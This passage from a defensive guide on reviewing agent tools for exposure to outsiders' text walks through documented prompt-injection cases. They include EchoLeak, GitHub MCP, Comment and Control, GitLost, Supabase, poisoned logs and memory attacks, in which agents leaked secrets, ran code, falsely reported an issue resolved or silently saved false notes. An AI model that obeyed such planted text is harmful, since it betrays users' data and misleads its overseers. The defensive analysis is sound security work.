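Calendars vary more in how they handle invitations. Some add an event as soon as the invitation arrives, while others wait until the user accepts it or admit only known senders. A reviewer needs to check this setting because it determines whether strangers' text can reach the calendar without the user doing anything. Accepting an invitation doesn't make its organiser trusted. A user who accepts a salesperson's invitation has agreed only to a meeting, and the salesperson can usually still edit the description. Security Boulevard's *Flaw in Anthropic Claude Extensions Can Lead to RCE in Google Calendar* mentions a finding by the security firm Miggo that outsiders could use Google Calendar invitations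 to get private data through Google's Gemini model.

A workplace chat normally requires an account, so an outsider needs an invitation or a stolen login to post. But many workspaces admit guests, and some share channels with other companies, which choose their own participants. If a program copies every enquiry from the company's website into a sales channel, anyone who fills in the web form can also write there. A supplier whose guest access ended last year may have left hundreds of posts that the agent can still find. Consumer messaging apps can be as open as email if they accept messages from any phone number.

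### Whose text is in each field

An email or event may look like one person's writing, but its fields can have several authors.

| Field | Who wrote it | What a reviewer may overlook |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Usually whoever started the thread | Colleagues' replies keep a stranger's subject line |
| Sender's display name | The sender | It is free text and can be somebody else's name |
| Body | The sender | It may contain passages that the mail program doesn't show |
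| Quoted thread | Earlier correspondents | The latest sender can alter it |
| Attachment | Whoever made the file | The sender may only have passed it on |
| Event title and description | The organiser | Both can change after the user accepts |

Quoted threads are the hardest part of an email to classify. If a colleague forwards a supplier's long email and adds "Can you deal with this?" at the top, the tool returns a message from the colleague's address, but the colleague wrote only five words of it. A supplier who replies to the colleague can also alter the quoted text so that the colleague appears to have approved a higher price.

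Chat tools may also return channel topics, members' profile texts and previews of linked web pages along with messages. The previews contain text from outside the workspace.

Some evidence suggests that checking a tool's fields individually finds exposure that judging the tool as a whole misses. Zhang and colleagues compared two automated reviewers that saw only the tools' descriptions. One judged each tool as a whole and missed 14 of the 95 tools the researchers had confirmed as vulnerable. Twelve of those 14 belonged to collaboration services, a group that includes Slack, Google Workspace and GitHub. The other reviewer traced individual fields and missed only one. It also flagged 143 tools, compared with 98 for the first, so part of its success came from flagging more. The extra flags are acceptable in a first pass, since a person can clear a wrongly flagged tool by looking at a sample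 result.

### Drafts, and tools that write

A tool that reads the user's drafts can expose the model to strangers' text, just as a tool that reads received mail can. When the user clicks "reply", most mail programs copy the original message into the draft. If a stranger wrote that message, a tool that returns the whole draft puts the stranger's text in the model's context, even if the user hasn't typed anything yet. Sequeira and Iqbal class a drafts tool as trusted because the mail program manages drafts itself. This works for a new message that the user typed, but not for a reply that quotes a stranger.

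Misclassifying a tool that reads the user's drafts could weaken a defence that relies on the classification. One check in Sequeira and Iqbal's system is whether a value in a proposed action came from a trusted tool. If a draft quotes a stranger's message, an account number in that message would appear to come from the user's drafts. The developer could have the tool return only the text above the quotation, but mail programs mark quotations differently and some people type their answers between the quoted lines. Unless the tool removes quotations reliably, a reviewer should classify the tool as exposing.

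Tools that write data can also expose the model to third-party content, because some return the whole record they have just changed. Zhang and colleagues give an example from Slack, where a user group is a named set of members whom colleagues can mention together. Someone other than the user puts instructions in a group's description. When the user later asks the agent to rename the group, the tool returns the updated record, including the description, and the model reads those instructions.

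Zhang and colleagues found support for this in the tool's source code but did not test it in Slack. A test would have required a paid workspace and an account with permission to manage user groups. The permission also limits who could plant the text, so the most likely author is a colleague or someone using a colleague's account. Such an attack seems fairly improbable, but it is a good reason not to skip a tool just because its name begins with "update".

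Checking such tools is mostly quick. In the same study, the tools that returned no outside text were more often ones that write or click, and many only confirmed what the caller had asked for. When a tool returns more than that, its developer can usually cut the result down to an identifier and a status. Zhang and colleagues recommend this when the task needs nothing else.

### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

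Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their organisation's email, files and chat history. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes how researchers at Aim Labs made it leak such data by sending one email, which could have come from anyone. When an employee later asked Copilot a question, it could retrieve the email together with internal material, follow the instructions in it, and cause data from its context to go to a server the attacker controlled. The employee didn't have to open the email or click on anything. Reddy and Gujral's case study of the flaw, *EchoLeak*, also describes a single email from an outsider with no login.

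A reviewer might have recorded Copilot as an internal tool because only employees could use it. This mistake is common with this kind of tool, and reviewers can detect it when the logged results include messages from addresses outside the organisation.

Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025 and Microsoft completed a fix in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports Microsoft's statement that nobody had exploited the flaw outside research, and Ravia adds that the company confirmed no customers were affected. Although Aim Labs develops protection against such attacks, Microsoft's decision to issue a fix is good evidence that the flaw was real.

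### A calendar event and Claude Desktop Extensions

In the second case, the attacker's text was in a Google Calendar event. The agent was Anthropic's Claude with Desktop Extensions, which connect it to services such as a calendar and to programs on the user's computer. LayerX's *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* reports that the event and a request as vague as "take care of it" were enough to make Claude run the attacker's code on that computer without the user's consent.

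On February 9, 2026, the browser security company LayerX reported a zero-click flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions that it says affects more than 10,000 active users and 50 extensions. These figures measure exposure. LayerX describes an attack that a criminal could carry out, but it doesn't name a victim. Anthropic declined to fix the flaw, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix*.

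The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol discuss a demonstration with the same parts in a post on tool annotations. They mainly blame the tool that ran the code, because a single planted instruction could make any agent with unrestricted command-line access leak data. Their argument about the severity of the harm is convincing, but the calendar tool would still expose the model to third-party content even if the agent could do nothing worse than write a summary.

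### Salt Labs' emails to Manus

In the third case, which TechRadar reported, researchers at Salt Labs sent emails containing hidden instructions to a Gmail account connected to Manus, a general-purpose agent. At first Manus told the account's owner that it had found malicious instructions, but Salt Labs concluded that it had already started to follow them and had stopped only because a security mechanism flagged the action as dangerous.

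The researchers then sent a small, harmless piece of disguised code. Manus decoded it, ran it on the server where the agent was working, and warned the owner afterwards. Salt Labs reported the problem through Meta's bug bounty programme and says the flaw has since been fixed.

The test shows that a stranger's email could cause code to run on the server. It doesn't show that anyone lost data, or how much a harmful program could have reached from there. Operators also have reason to be careful about relying on warnings in the chat, since the agent may have acted before a warning appears. The log of tool calls is a better record of what the agent did first.

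### An inbox that 2,000 people failed to exploit

An agent can also resist many hostile emails. In *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant*, Willison (2026) describes a public challenge by Fernando Irarrázaval, who invited people to email his test agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6, and make it reveal a secret. After about 6,000 attempts, nobody had succeeded.

This is encouraging evidence about the model, though the agent had an easier job than many real agents do. Its instructions told it never to reveal credentials, run code or send data to outside destinations on the basis of an email. An agent that has to forward invoices to an accountant would need exceptions to such broad rules, and an attacker could try to make a request look like one. The participants also had only one way to succeed. An operator can reasonably treat the result as a reason to use a strong model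 and write clear rules, but the inbox tool is still exposing.

### Narrower results

An operator can reduce what a mail tool returns in several ways.

| What the tool returns | Outsiders' text that can still arrive | What the agent can no longer do |
|---|---|---|
| Messages from known senders only | Text that known senders quote, forward or attach | Answer new customers or job applicants |
| Headers only, meaning sender, subject and time | Subjects and display names | Summarise or answer messages |
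| Plain text without attachments | The whole body, including quotations | Read invoices and contracts sent as files |

Restricting the tool to known senders suits a personal assistant that deals with family and a few colleagues. The tool should compare the full address, because a stranger can copy a display name. It should also use a list the user has approved, because some mail programs save everyone the user has ever answered as a contact, and a list built from contacts may be much longer than the user expects. The filter will not stop an intruder who takes over a known sender's account.

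According to SOC Prime's *CVE-2025-32711 Vulnerability*, Microsoft offers a related option that lets an organisation use data-protection labels to stop Copilot from processing external email. Ravia wrote that, to the best of the researchers' knowledge, no administrator's setting could have prevented EchoLeak, so either the option was added later or the researchers did not know about it. It would suit a team that uses Copilot mainly to search internal documents, but not a sales department.

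If the agent only has to notice that the dentist has replied, the tool can return just the message headers. The subject or display name can still contain a short instruction, which is why Zhang and colleagues regard length limits as only partial protection. If the user has already chosen which senders matter, the tool can return a category such as "dentist" and the time of arrival, with no text from the message.

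Removing attachments gives limited protection. A tool without attachments would still have returned the instructions in the EchoLeak and Manus cases, which were in the emails themselves. The main benefit is that the agent doesn't also read long files, whose authors the sender may not know. As with web pages, the tool should remove hidden passages before it converts the email body to plain text.

Some measures limit what can happen after the agent has read a message. Considus' *Prompt injection, where each Proton Bridge MCP defence stops* (2026) describes a mail server for agents that leaves out certain tools, refuses to send to some recipients depending on where their addresses appeared, and deletes attachments automatically. Refusing a recipient can stop an agent from sending private mail to an attacker, but the attacker's email is still in the context and could distort a summary.

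Calendar tools are easier to restrict, because many scheduling tasks need only the times when the user is busy. A tool that returns only start and end times could be used to find a free hour on Thursday without exposing the model to event titles or descriptions. It would have kept the text of LayerX's event away from Claude, but it couldn't be used to find out what a meeting was about or whether it was worth moving.

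## Issue trackers, code hosts and support desks

An issue tracker holds reports of faults and requests for changes. A code host such as GitHub stores a project's code, usually alongside its tracker, and a support desk turns customers' enquiries into tickets. These services invite outsiders to write, whereas strangers can write to an inbox whether or not its owner wants them to. An agent connected to one of these services often has the job of reading what outsiders send.

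### Who can contribute and what it costs them

On a public GitHub repository, anyone with a free account can usually open an issue, comment on somebody else's, or open a pull request, which proposes a change to the code. A support form may not require an account, and an email gateway, which turns messages sent to a support address into tickets, will normally accept mail from anybody. Some companies let only customers file tickets, but a stranger can often become a customer by starting a free trial.

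Requiring an account does little to slow a determined attacker. Datadog, a monitoring company, found malicious pull requests in one of its own projects. It reports that a single account opened 16 pull requests and two issues and posted eight comments between February 27 and March 2, 2026, across nine repositories at six organisations. Whoever ran the account claimed to be an AI agent. If that is true, such contributions would take even less effort to make.

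### Fields that carry contributors' text

| Field | Who usually writes it | What a reviewer may overlook |
|---|---|---|
| Issue title | Whoever opened the issue | A tool that only lists issues still returns it |
| Issue body and comments | The opener and anyone who replies | They can contain text that the web page doesn't display |
| Pull request title and description | The contributor | A reviewing agent reads them along with the code |
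| Branch name | The contributor | It looks like a technical identifier, but a person chose the words |
| Changed files | The contributor | Code comments, documentation and test data are also text |
| Ticket fields | The customer | A form may limit a field's length without limiting its content |
| Customer record | The customer at sign-up, then staff | The "company name" is whatever the customer typed |

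The model often receives several of these fields together. Microsoft describes AI tools that review a pull request by reading its title, description, comments and diff (the list of changed lines).

Titles deserve as much attention as longer fields. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* links to a case involving Cline, a coding tool. The 4,000 figure comes from a headline, so it is weak evidence of the damage. Operators can't count on a vendor to fix such a problem quickly. In this case, the researcher reported the flaw privately on January 1, 2026, sent three more messages, and published on February 9 after getting no reply.

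The minimum a tool needs to return depends on the agent's job. An agent that reports how many open faults affect each release needs only issue numbers, statuses and labels that the project's own members applied. An agent that drafts replies to customers needs the latest message and perhaps an order number, but usually not the customer's full message history.

### Why "our issue tracker" is often wrong

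A private tracker can contain text written by third parties even if only employees can log in, so it is a common mistake to classify one as internal because of its login. A form on the company's website may create tickets directly. An error monitor may file a report that includes whatever a user had typed when the program crashed, and an engineer may paste in a customer's email.

A reviewer can detect the mistake by tracing ten recent items to whoever wrote the text. The account listed as the creator is only a starting point, because it may belong to a program. A displayed name is even weaker evidence, because an outsider can copy a maintainer's name.

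Suppose a company traces the origin of the text in ten tickets from its private tracker. Engineers wrote four of them from scratch. The support desk's integration filed three that contain customers' messages, the error monitor filed two that contain users' input, and an engineer pasted a supplier's email into the last. All ten list a company account as their creator, but six contain text written by outsiders.

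One such item is enough to classify the tool as exposing. Finding none is less conclusive. If a share $p$ of all items contains outsiders' text, the chance that ten items picked at random include none of it is

$$(1-p)^{10}$$

The check misses outsiders' text about 3% of the time when it appears in 30% of items, and about 35% of the time when it appears in 10%. A reviewer who finds none should therefore also look at the tracker's settings and list every form, mailbox and program that can create or change a ticket.

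### The GitHub MCP case

In May 2025, two researchers at the security company Invariant Labs showed how an issue on a public repository could expose the contents of private ones. Their report, *GitHub MCP Exploited*, describes a test of GitHub's official MCP server, which lets an agent read issues and files and open pull requests.

The researchers connected the server to Claude Desktop, running Claude 4 Opus, and to a GitHub account they had set up with a public repository for a Pacman game and several private repositories. Anyone on GitHub could open an issue on the public repository, and the researchers planted instructions in one. Acting as the account's owner, they asked the agent to look at the open issues. It read the planted text, fetched material from the private repositories and published it in a pull request on the public one, revealing the names of private projects, the owner's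 plan to move to South America and the owner's salary.

The agent could do this because it had what Willison calls the "lethal trifecta" in *GitHub MCP Exploited*: access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions and a way to send data out. By default, Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call, so an attentive user could have stopped the agent when it tried to read a private repository. Invariant Labs points out that many users choose to allow every call and stop watching.

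Invariant Labs does not blame the server's code, and argues that GitHub could not solve the problem by patching the server alone. It recommends restricting an agent to one repository per session, which would have kept the agent out of the private repositories once it had opened the public one. Invariant Labs sells software that enforces such rules, but the reasoning doesn't depend on its product. The rule would also prevent an agent from tracing a fault from an app into a shared library that the team keeps in another repository.

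GitHub later added several protections to the server. In August, GitHub (2025) announced that the hosted version would scan what agents send to tools in public repositories and block any call containing an exposed secret, such as a credential, unless the user chose to proceed. The scan would probably not have stopped the leak in the test, because the leaked salary and plan to move abroad are not credentials.

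In December, GitHub (2025) announced that the server would remove hidden text from issues and pull requests by default. There is some evidence that people plant such text. According to rulestack's *83 hidden commands in GitHub issues and PRs targeted CI*, the security company Radware found 83 issues, pull requests and comments that contained hidden commands. The filter would not have helped in Invariant Labs' test, where the instructions were visible.

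The same release added an optional lockdown mode, which hides text in public repositories written by people without push access (permission to change the code directly). If the user had turned it on, it could have kept the planted issue away from the agent. GitHub's announcement listed the affected tools, which included those for reading a particular issue or pull request but not those for listing or searching issues, which may also return titles and bodies. Operators who rely on lockdown should test the listing and search tools with an issue opened from an outside account.

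### When a contribution starts the agent

In Invariant Labs' test, nothing happened until the user asked about the issues. Many projects instead set up an agent to run whenever somebody opens an issue or a pull request. GitHub's *Example*, a guide to maintaining a public repository with agents, warns that anyone can trigger these runs and use up the project's computing budget.

Automatic triggering increases the exposure in three ways. The outsider decides when the agent reads the text, and can choose a time when no maintainer is watching. They can also try again by opening a new issue, and if the agent replies in public, they can see from each reply how the last attempt went. Finally, the agent has no specific user request to judge an odd instruction against. Its standing task may be as broad as "respond to new issues", which makes almost any request in an issue seem relevant.

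Some triggers only appear to involve a person. For example, a workflow may start when an issue is assigned, but a program rather than a maintainer may do the assigning. The reviewer should check whether, earlier in the chain of events, a person read the text and chose to pass it on. If nobody did, the classification should record that outsiders can start the agent.

GitHub can limit how often a workflow runs. This controls costs and slows repeated attempts, but one run may be all an attacker needs.

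### Comment and Control

In April 2026, the security engineer Aonan Guan disclosed an attack he named Comment and Control, which targets agents that run in GitHub Actions, GitHub's system for running programs in response to events in a repository. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports that he worked with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University and confirmed that the attack worked on Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub Copilot Agent.

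ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026), which reproduces the opening of Guan's disclosure, reports that the attacker's text was in pull requests and issues from outside contributors. The agents read this text as part of their task and leaked the repository's API keys and access tokens. In the Claude case, according to OODA Loop's *Three AI coding agents leaked secrets through a single prompt injection*, Guan put an instruction in a pull request's title and the agent posted its own API key as a comment.

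A firewall that blocks unfamiliar websites would not have prevented that leak, because the attacker needed only a GitHub comment, and posting those was the agent's normal work. The potential damage depends on what else is on the machine that runs the job. According to Microsoft, a project may have put secrets there such as cloud credentials and tokens for publishing software packages.

Some projects were more open to the attack than others. According to OODA Loop, GitHub Actions by default withholds secrets from pull requests from forks (outsiders' own copies of a repository) when the project uses a particular kind of trigger. A reviewer therefore has to check the workflow's trigger before concluding that any account holder could obtain its keys. The products also differed in what started the agent. Opening a pull request could be enough, but in the Copilot case described in Techzine's *AI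 agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection*, a person first assigned the issue to Copilot. That person had a chance to notice something wrong if the instructions were visible.

Researchers found more flaws of this kind within months. SC Media's *AI coding tools vulnerable to malicious GitHub issues* describes flaws found by the company Novee Security, including one in a workflow that used OpenAI's Codex to detect duplicate issues. In that workflow, an attacker could have one agent create a file that influenced a second. Vendors issued fixes, but Novee Security found similar configurations in more than 100 public repositories and urged companies to check their workflows and restrict their tokens' permissions. Updating a vendor's tool doesn't necessarily correct a project's own workflow file, so the project may have to update the tool and edit the file.

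GitHub took a more general approach with Agentic Workflows, a newer product that lets teams write automated tasks for an agent in plain language. According to GitHub's *Under the hood*, the product's designers assumed that an agent would try to read and write things it shouldn't, so they kept credentials in separate containers that the agent can't open. The agent can only propose changes. Once it has finished, other software checks that the project allows each type of change, limits the number of changes and removes any secrets. GitHub then publishes the changes. This design directly addresses the theft of keys but gives less protection to private text that doesn't look like a key.

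### GitLost

In July 2026, Noma Security published an attack on Agentic Workflows that obtained such text. Levi's *GitLost* describes a workflow that started when an issue was assigned, read the issue's title and body, and posted a comment in response. The agent also had permission to read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones.

Anyone with a GitHub account could open an issue in the organisation's public repository. Levi's issue looked like a routine request from a sales executive who had just met a customer. An automation assigned the issue, which started the agent. The agent fetched the README files from a public and a private repository and posted their contents in a public comment. GitHub had guardrails meant to prevent this, but Levi tried several variations and found one that got past them.

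Noma Security calls this a critical vulnerability in GitHub's product. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) puts more weight on how the workflow was set up, which seems fair because an agent that answers public issues rarely needs to read private code. Noma Security also ran the test on its own repositories, so the test is not evidence that any organisation lost data. But a team might well give an agent access to every repository so that it could look up related code, without considering that strangers could then ask it for private code.

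At the time of the disclosure, GitHub had not fixed the code or documented the problem, according to The Next Web's *‘GitLost’*. IT Magazine's *GitLost* reports that Noma Security told GitHub before publishing, and that it advised companies to give agents only the permissions they need and to restrict what agents can post in public.

GitHub's guide to repository maintenance describes three controls that bear on the case, though nothing in it presents them as a response to GitLost.

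- Public repositories by default filter out text from authors below a set level of trust, one of several that GitHub calls integrity levels. With this default in force, an outsider's issue would not have reached the agent.
- A project must declare each type of change an agent may make. This would not have stopped the leak, because the workflow had permission to post comments.
- A project can limit which repositories the agent reads. The guide's sample setting allows every repository in the organisation, which would have included the private one. To prevent a similar leak, an operator should name only the repositories the task requires.

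### Limiting whose reports the agent reads

Operators can limit this exposure by running the agent only for collaborators, by having a maintainer approve each contribution, or by having the tool return only structured fields. Each approach makes the agent miss some legitimate reports.

| Control | Outsiders' text that can still arrive | Reports the agent would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Run only for collaborators | Whatever collaborators paste or quote | Faults that only ordinary users have noticed |
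| Require a maintainer's approval | Anything a maintainer has approved | Reports that nobody has read yet, including urgent ones |
| Return only structured fields | Values within each field's format | Faults that fit no category, and details given only in the description |

Suppose a user reports on a Friday night that a photo app deletes the original pictures if the phone's clock is wrong. An agent that runs only for collaborators never receives the report. With an approval rule, the agent receives it once a maintainer approves it, perhaps on Monday. An agent that receives structured fields immediately gets the information that somebody on version 4.2 has lost data, but not the detail about the clock.

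Running a tool only for collaborators gives strong protection when the software can tell who wrote the text. GitHub offers this through lockdown mode, which still applied only to public repositories in August 2026, according to Classmethod's *Reducing Prompt Injection Risk with GitHub MCP Lockdown Mode* (2026). Lockdown mode would therefore not protect a private tracker that receives customers' messages through a form. Other author filters may also fail there, because the integration's account files the message and the filter may trust that account. Filters can also have bugs, such as one described in Docker's *CVE-2026-48529* that could make lockdown mode let outsiders' text through on a server that several users shared.

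A collaborators-only rule suits an agent that changes code, but it defeats the purpose of an agent that sorts incoming reports. GitHub's guide recommends a looser setting for sorting and describes the sorting agent as seeing all incoming content, so that nothing goes unnoticed. But by the guide's own definitions, that setting excludes people with no prior relationship to the project, who could easily include the user who lost photos.

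GitHub lets projects treat a thumbs-up or a heart from a trusted member as approval for agents to read an item. People also use a thumbs-up to say that they have the same problem or want the feature, so a maintainer could accidentally approve an outsider's text. A dedicated label such as "agent may read" would be clearer. The operator should also check what happens if the author edits the text after approval, and whether the maintainer saw everything the tool will return.

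Structured fields work well when maintainers know in advance what to ask and can offer menus for the version, device and type of fault, but a box marked "other" still lets reporters enter free text.

A project can reduce the loss by dividing the work between two agents. The first reads every report but has no access to private data and can only choose labels from a fixed list. The second can change code but reads only what a maintainer has approved. Planted text could still make the first agent choose the wrong label, so a label alone should not start the second agent.

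Support desks can use a similar division, although they can't restrict reading to collaborators, since nearly every ticket comes from outside. The agent can read the customer's message and draft a reply for an employee to send. Its lookup tool should return only the record of the customer who opened the ticket, and software outside the model should use the customer's verified login to select that record. If the agent can search by any name that appears in a message, one customer may be able to get another's details.

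## Files, databases, logs and memory that hold outsiders' text

Programs usually copy a customer's message from the support desk into databases, error logs and search indexes, and an agent may save a summary of it in its own notes. Copying the text doesn't change who wrote it, and neither does requiring a login to read it, as with a private issue tracker.

However, copying can make the author harder to identify. An email includes the sender's address, but a database row may list only the program that saved it.

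### Cloned repositories and installed packages

A stranger's text can reach a developer's disk without the developer choosing it or reading it:

1. A stranger writes a setup guide for a small library and publishes it with the code.
2. A developer installs a package that depends on the library, and the installer copies the guide to the developer's disk.
3. The app stops working, and the developer asks an agent to find out why.
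4. The agent opens the guide with a file-reading tool, which puts the stranger's text in the context.

The developer may never have heard of the library. An update can also replace the guide, so the agent may later read text that nobody checked at installation.

Zhao and colleagues included both local files and repositories in their benchmark. For local files, they put instructions in a to-do list on the agent's server and gave the agent an ordinary request to inspect files, in 50 variations. All four repository cases relied on the agent running harmful code. These attacks often succeeded, but four cases are too few for a reliable success rate, and they are better evidence of the danger of running a stranger's code than of reading it.

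### Customers' text in a database

A delivery note can travel from an online shop's checkout to an analyst's agent in four steps:

1. A customer types "leave it with the neighbour at number 9" into the delivery box.
2. The shop's order program saves the note in its orders table.
3. A nightly job copies the note into a table for reports, in a column called "comment".
4. An analyst asks an agent why parcels to one town arrive late, and the agent's query returns the comments along with the dates.

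The customer filled in a form whose contents are stored in the database, but never had access to the database itself. The agent might need only the dates, depots and delivery statuses to answer the analyst. A tool that returned only those columns would leave out the customer's words.

In 2025, researchers at General Analysis showed how text in a database could lead an agent to leak private data through an MCP server from Supabase, a database provider. Willison (2025) describes the scenario in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*. A customer files a support ticket containing instructions, and a developer asks the agent in Cursor, a code editor, to list the latest tickets. The agent reads the customer's message, copies credentials from a private table and posts them in the ticket, where the customer can see them.

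According to Pomerium's *When AI Has Root*, the customer's account could only create its own tickets and messages, and even human support staff could not access the sensitive tables. The developer's agent could read them because it used a role exempt from the database's row-level rules. Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) objects that its server does not bypass those rules, but acknowledges that the server had higher privileges in this case. Both accounts can be true, because a rule can be in force without applying to every role.

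This was a demonstration, and in September 2025 Supabase said it knew of no report of a customer's data leaking through MCP. The company had added warnings to query results that told the model not to follow commands in the results, and found that this reduced the risk but didn't eliminate it.

Supabase now recommends turning on read-only mode by default. As Willison points out, this stops the agent from sending data back by writing it to the database. But the customer's text still reaches the model, and another of the agent's tools could send the data out.

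Supabase also advises developers to connect agents to test databases or anonymised copies instead of live data. An anonymised copy may still contain outsiders' text. If the process replaces names and addresses but keeps the delivery notes, any instructions in those notes will remain.

### Request strings in logs and error reports

A website's error log can contain text from anyone who visits the site:

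1. A visitor requests a page and sends a User-Agent header, which normally names the visitor's browser but can contain any text the visitor chooses.
2. The website's program fails and copies the header into its error log.
3. A logging service collects the entry and makes it searchable.
4. An engineer asks an agent what went wrong, and the log-reading tool returns the entry.

Tenable's *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Gemini Cloud Assist Prompt Injection Vulnerability* (2025) documents prompt injection through logs in a Google assistant that summarises them. The security company's researchers put instructions in the User-Agent header of a web request, and the assistant processed them when a user asked about the logs. Even asking which cloud function had run most recently could trigger this. The researchers warned that an attacker could use the flaw to show the user a phishing link or misuse services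 connected to the assistant.

The researchers ran this attack, too, as a demonstration against a mock victim, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Gemini Trifecta Highlights Dangers of Indirect Prompt Injection*. Tenable told Google about the flaw in December 2024, and Google reported a fix in March 2025. The assistant no longer displays clickable links in its log summaries. This makes phishing harder, but visitors' text can still enter the context, so a reviewer should classify the log tool as exposing.

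An agent can still read a hostile request that a firewall has blocked if the firewall logs its text. SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad* describes a 2026 demonstration by Tenet Security, a startup that sells protection against rogue agents. Cloudflare's firewall blocked a request and logged it word for word. When an analyst asked an agent to review the event, the agent pointed the organisation's domain at an address the attacker controlled, then reported the issue as resolved. Tenet says this worked nine times out of ten against Claude Code. Security logs need particular care because those that record blocked requests are likely to contain more hostile text than ordinary logs.

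Some error monitors accept reports from the public by design. Sentry, which collects crash reports from apps, gives each project a key that developers can safely publish because it doesn't let anyone read data. Sentry's *Data Source Name (DSN)* page says people could abuse the key to send a project any information, but that this is rare.

In June 2026, Tenet showed that coding agents could act on false reports sent this way. The Next Web's *Agentjacking* reports that the agents ran Tenet's code in 85% of controlled tests. Tenet also found 2,388 organisations with exposed keys. These organisations could receive a false report, but some may not have an agent that would read it and act on it.

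Agents at more than 100 companies ran Tenet's test code, according to SC Media's *Agentjacking attack exploits AI coding tools with fake error reports*. It remains unclear whether real attackers have used the method, according to CPO Magazine. Sentry added a filter for one string but declined to fix the underlying problem, so operators can't rely on Sentry to remove hostile text.

### Web pages that become memories

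Many agents keep notes between sessions, known as memory, so that users don't have to repeat their preferences. A note can preserve a stranger's claim long after the page it came from has left the context:

1. A user asks an agent to compare hotels, and the agent fetches a page that a stranger published.
2. The agent summarises the page and saves a note saying that the Harbour Hotel accepts only bank transfers.
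3. The session ends. The page is no longer in the context, but the note stays in memory.
4. A month later, the user asks the agent to book the hotel. The application loads the note into the new session, and the agent suggests a bank transfer.

The agent might not use a web tool in the second session, so a reviewer who looks only at that session's tool calls will find no sign of the page. The agent may not even call a memory tool, because some applications load the notes automatically. The reviewer should therefore classify automatic loading as if it were a tool. An operator who tracks whether a session has read outside text should carry that record over with the note.

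IT Pro's *Trust your AI agents?* describes a similar proof of concept from Forcepoint. Hidden text on a web page entered a travel assistant's memory, and the assistant later recommended a fake provider.

*When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, a July 2026 paper, measures a related attack that begins with an email. According to The Hacker News' *New MemGhost Attack Plants Persistent False Memories in AI Agents* (2026), the main target was OpenClaw, which keeps its memory in text files and loads the core ones at the start of every session. An attack counted as successful only if the agent saved a false note without mentioning it in its reply and the note affected a later session. One of the false notes was that the user's daily limit for sending money had risen to $10,000.

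In tests using 56 cases, the attack succeeded in 87.5% of runs against OpenClaw running on GPT-5.4 and checking email in the background, and in 71.4% of runs against an agent built with Anthropic's Claude Code software and running on Sonnet 4.6. The attack generally succeeded less often when the user could see the agent's reply.

These results show that a user can't count on the agent's reply to reveal what it has saved. They come from isolated benchmark runs, not attacks on real users. Each run began with the email already in an inbox that the agent read, so the results don't measure how many such emails a spam filter would stop.

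Forcepoint recommends checking notes before they enter memory and rejecting, quarantining or marking the risky ones. The application can also ask the user to confirm a note. This works better if the request shows where the claim came from, since a user who has never stayed at the Harbour Hotel can't tell whether the note about bank transfers is true.

### Shared documents and company-wide search

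A shared folder can contain outsiders' text even if its owner believes that only staff can write there. A supplier may still have an editing link from a project that ended last year, and recruiters may save job applicants' CVs in the folder. Employees also upload contracts that other companies drafted, and a program may add transcripts of calls with customers. IT Pro reports that, according to Forcepoint, the places where hostile text could enter an agent's memory include shared documents, PDFs and knowledge-base articles.

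A company-wide search tool makes it harder to control whether the model reads outsiders' text. With a file reader, the user or the agent has to choose a document. A search tool returns passages that resemble the question from anywhere in its index, so a question about the company's hiring policy might bring back part of an applicant's CV.

Many document search tools return only what the user has permission to read, so a director with access to every folder may receive more outsiders' text than a new employee who can read only one team's documents.

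The operator can narrow the tool by indexing only folders where a known team publishes finished documents. The agent can then answer questions about the hiring policy but can't find a particular applicant or compare suppliers' contracts. A tool that returns only titles and links can pass on much less text from outsiders, but the user has to open the documents to find the answer.

### When exposure depends on the argument

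A file reader can expose the model to third-party content in one call and not in the next, depending on which file it opens. Notes that the user wrote contain no third-party content, while a file from a downloaded archive may be written entirely by third parties. A database tool varies in the same way, depending on whether the query retrieves delivery statuses or comments.

A reviewer can classify such a tool by its worst case, by the directory or table it reads, or by the recorded origin of each item.

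| Basis for the classification | Main cost | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case: the most exposing item the tool can open | Precautions apply even to the user's own notes | The reviewer overlooks a place the tool can reach |
| Directory or table | Somebody has to keep the list of locations up to date | Somebody moves or pastes outside text into a trusted location |
| Recorded origin of each item | Every program that copies text must copy its origin too | The record is missing or wrong |

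Suppose a file tool reads 700 items from a user's notes folder and 300 from the downloads folder in a month. The user pasted web articles into 20 of the notes and wrote 60 of the files in the downloads folder, so 260 items contain outside text (20 notes and 240 downloads). Classifying by worst case flags all 1,000 items. Classifying by directory flags all 300 downloads, including the user's own 60 files, and misses the 20 notes with pasted articles. Complete records of origin would flag exactly the 260, but pasted text often arrives without its source, so the articles in those 20 notes are likely to lack a record.

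Classifying a tool by its worst case is the best starting point because it requires the least information. An operator who finds this too restrictive can split the file reader into two tools, one that opens only the notes folder and one that opens everything else. Ordinary code should enforce the folder restriction, as with fields extracted from a web page. The notes tool may still occasionally return an article that someone pasted into a note, which the operator has to accept or prevent.

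Recording the origin of each item is most useful for memory, where a single file may contain both the user's preferences and claims from web pages. Classifying by directory can't separate them. If an item has no recorded origin, the application should treat it as outside text.

### Tracing who writes each field

To find out whether outsiders' text can reach a field, a reviewer can work backwards from the tool's result:

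1. Pick one field in the result that can hold free text.
2. List every process that writes to it, including forms, imports, scheduled jobs, other agents and screens where staff type.
3. If a process copies its text from somewhere else, list every process that writes there too.
4. Stop only at the person who composed the text or at a fixed value in a program's code.

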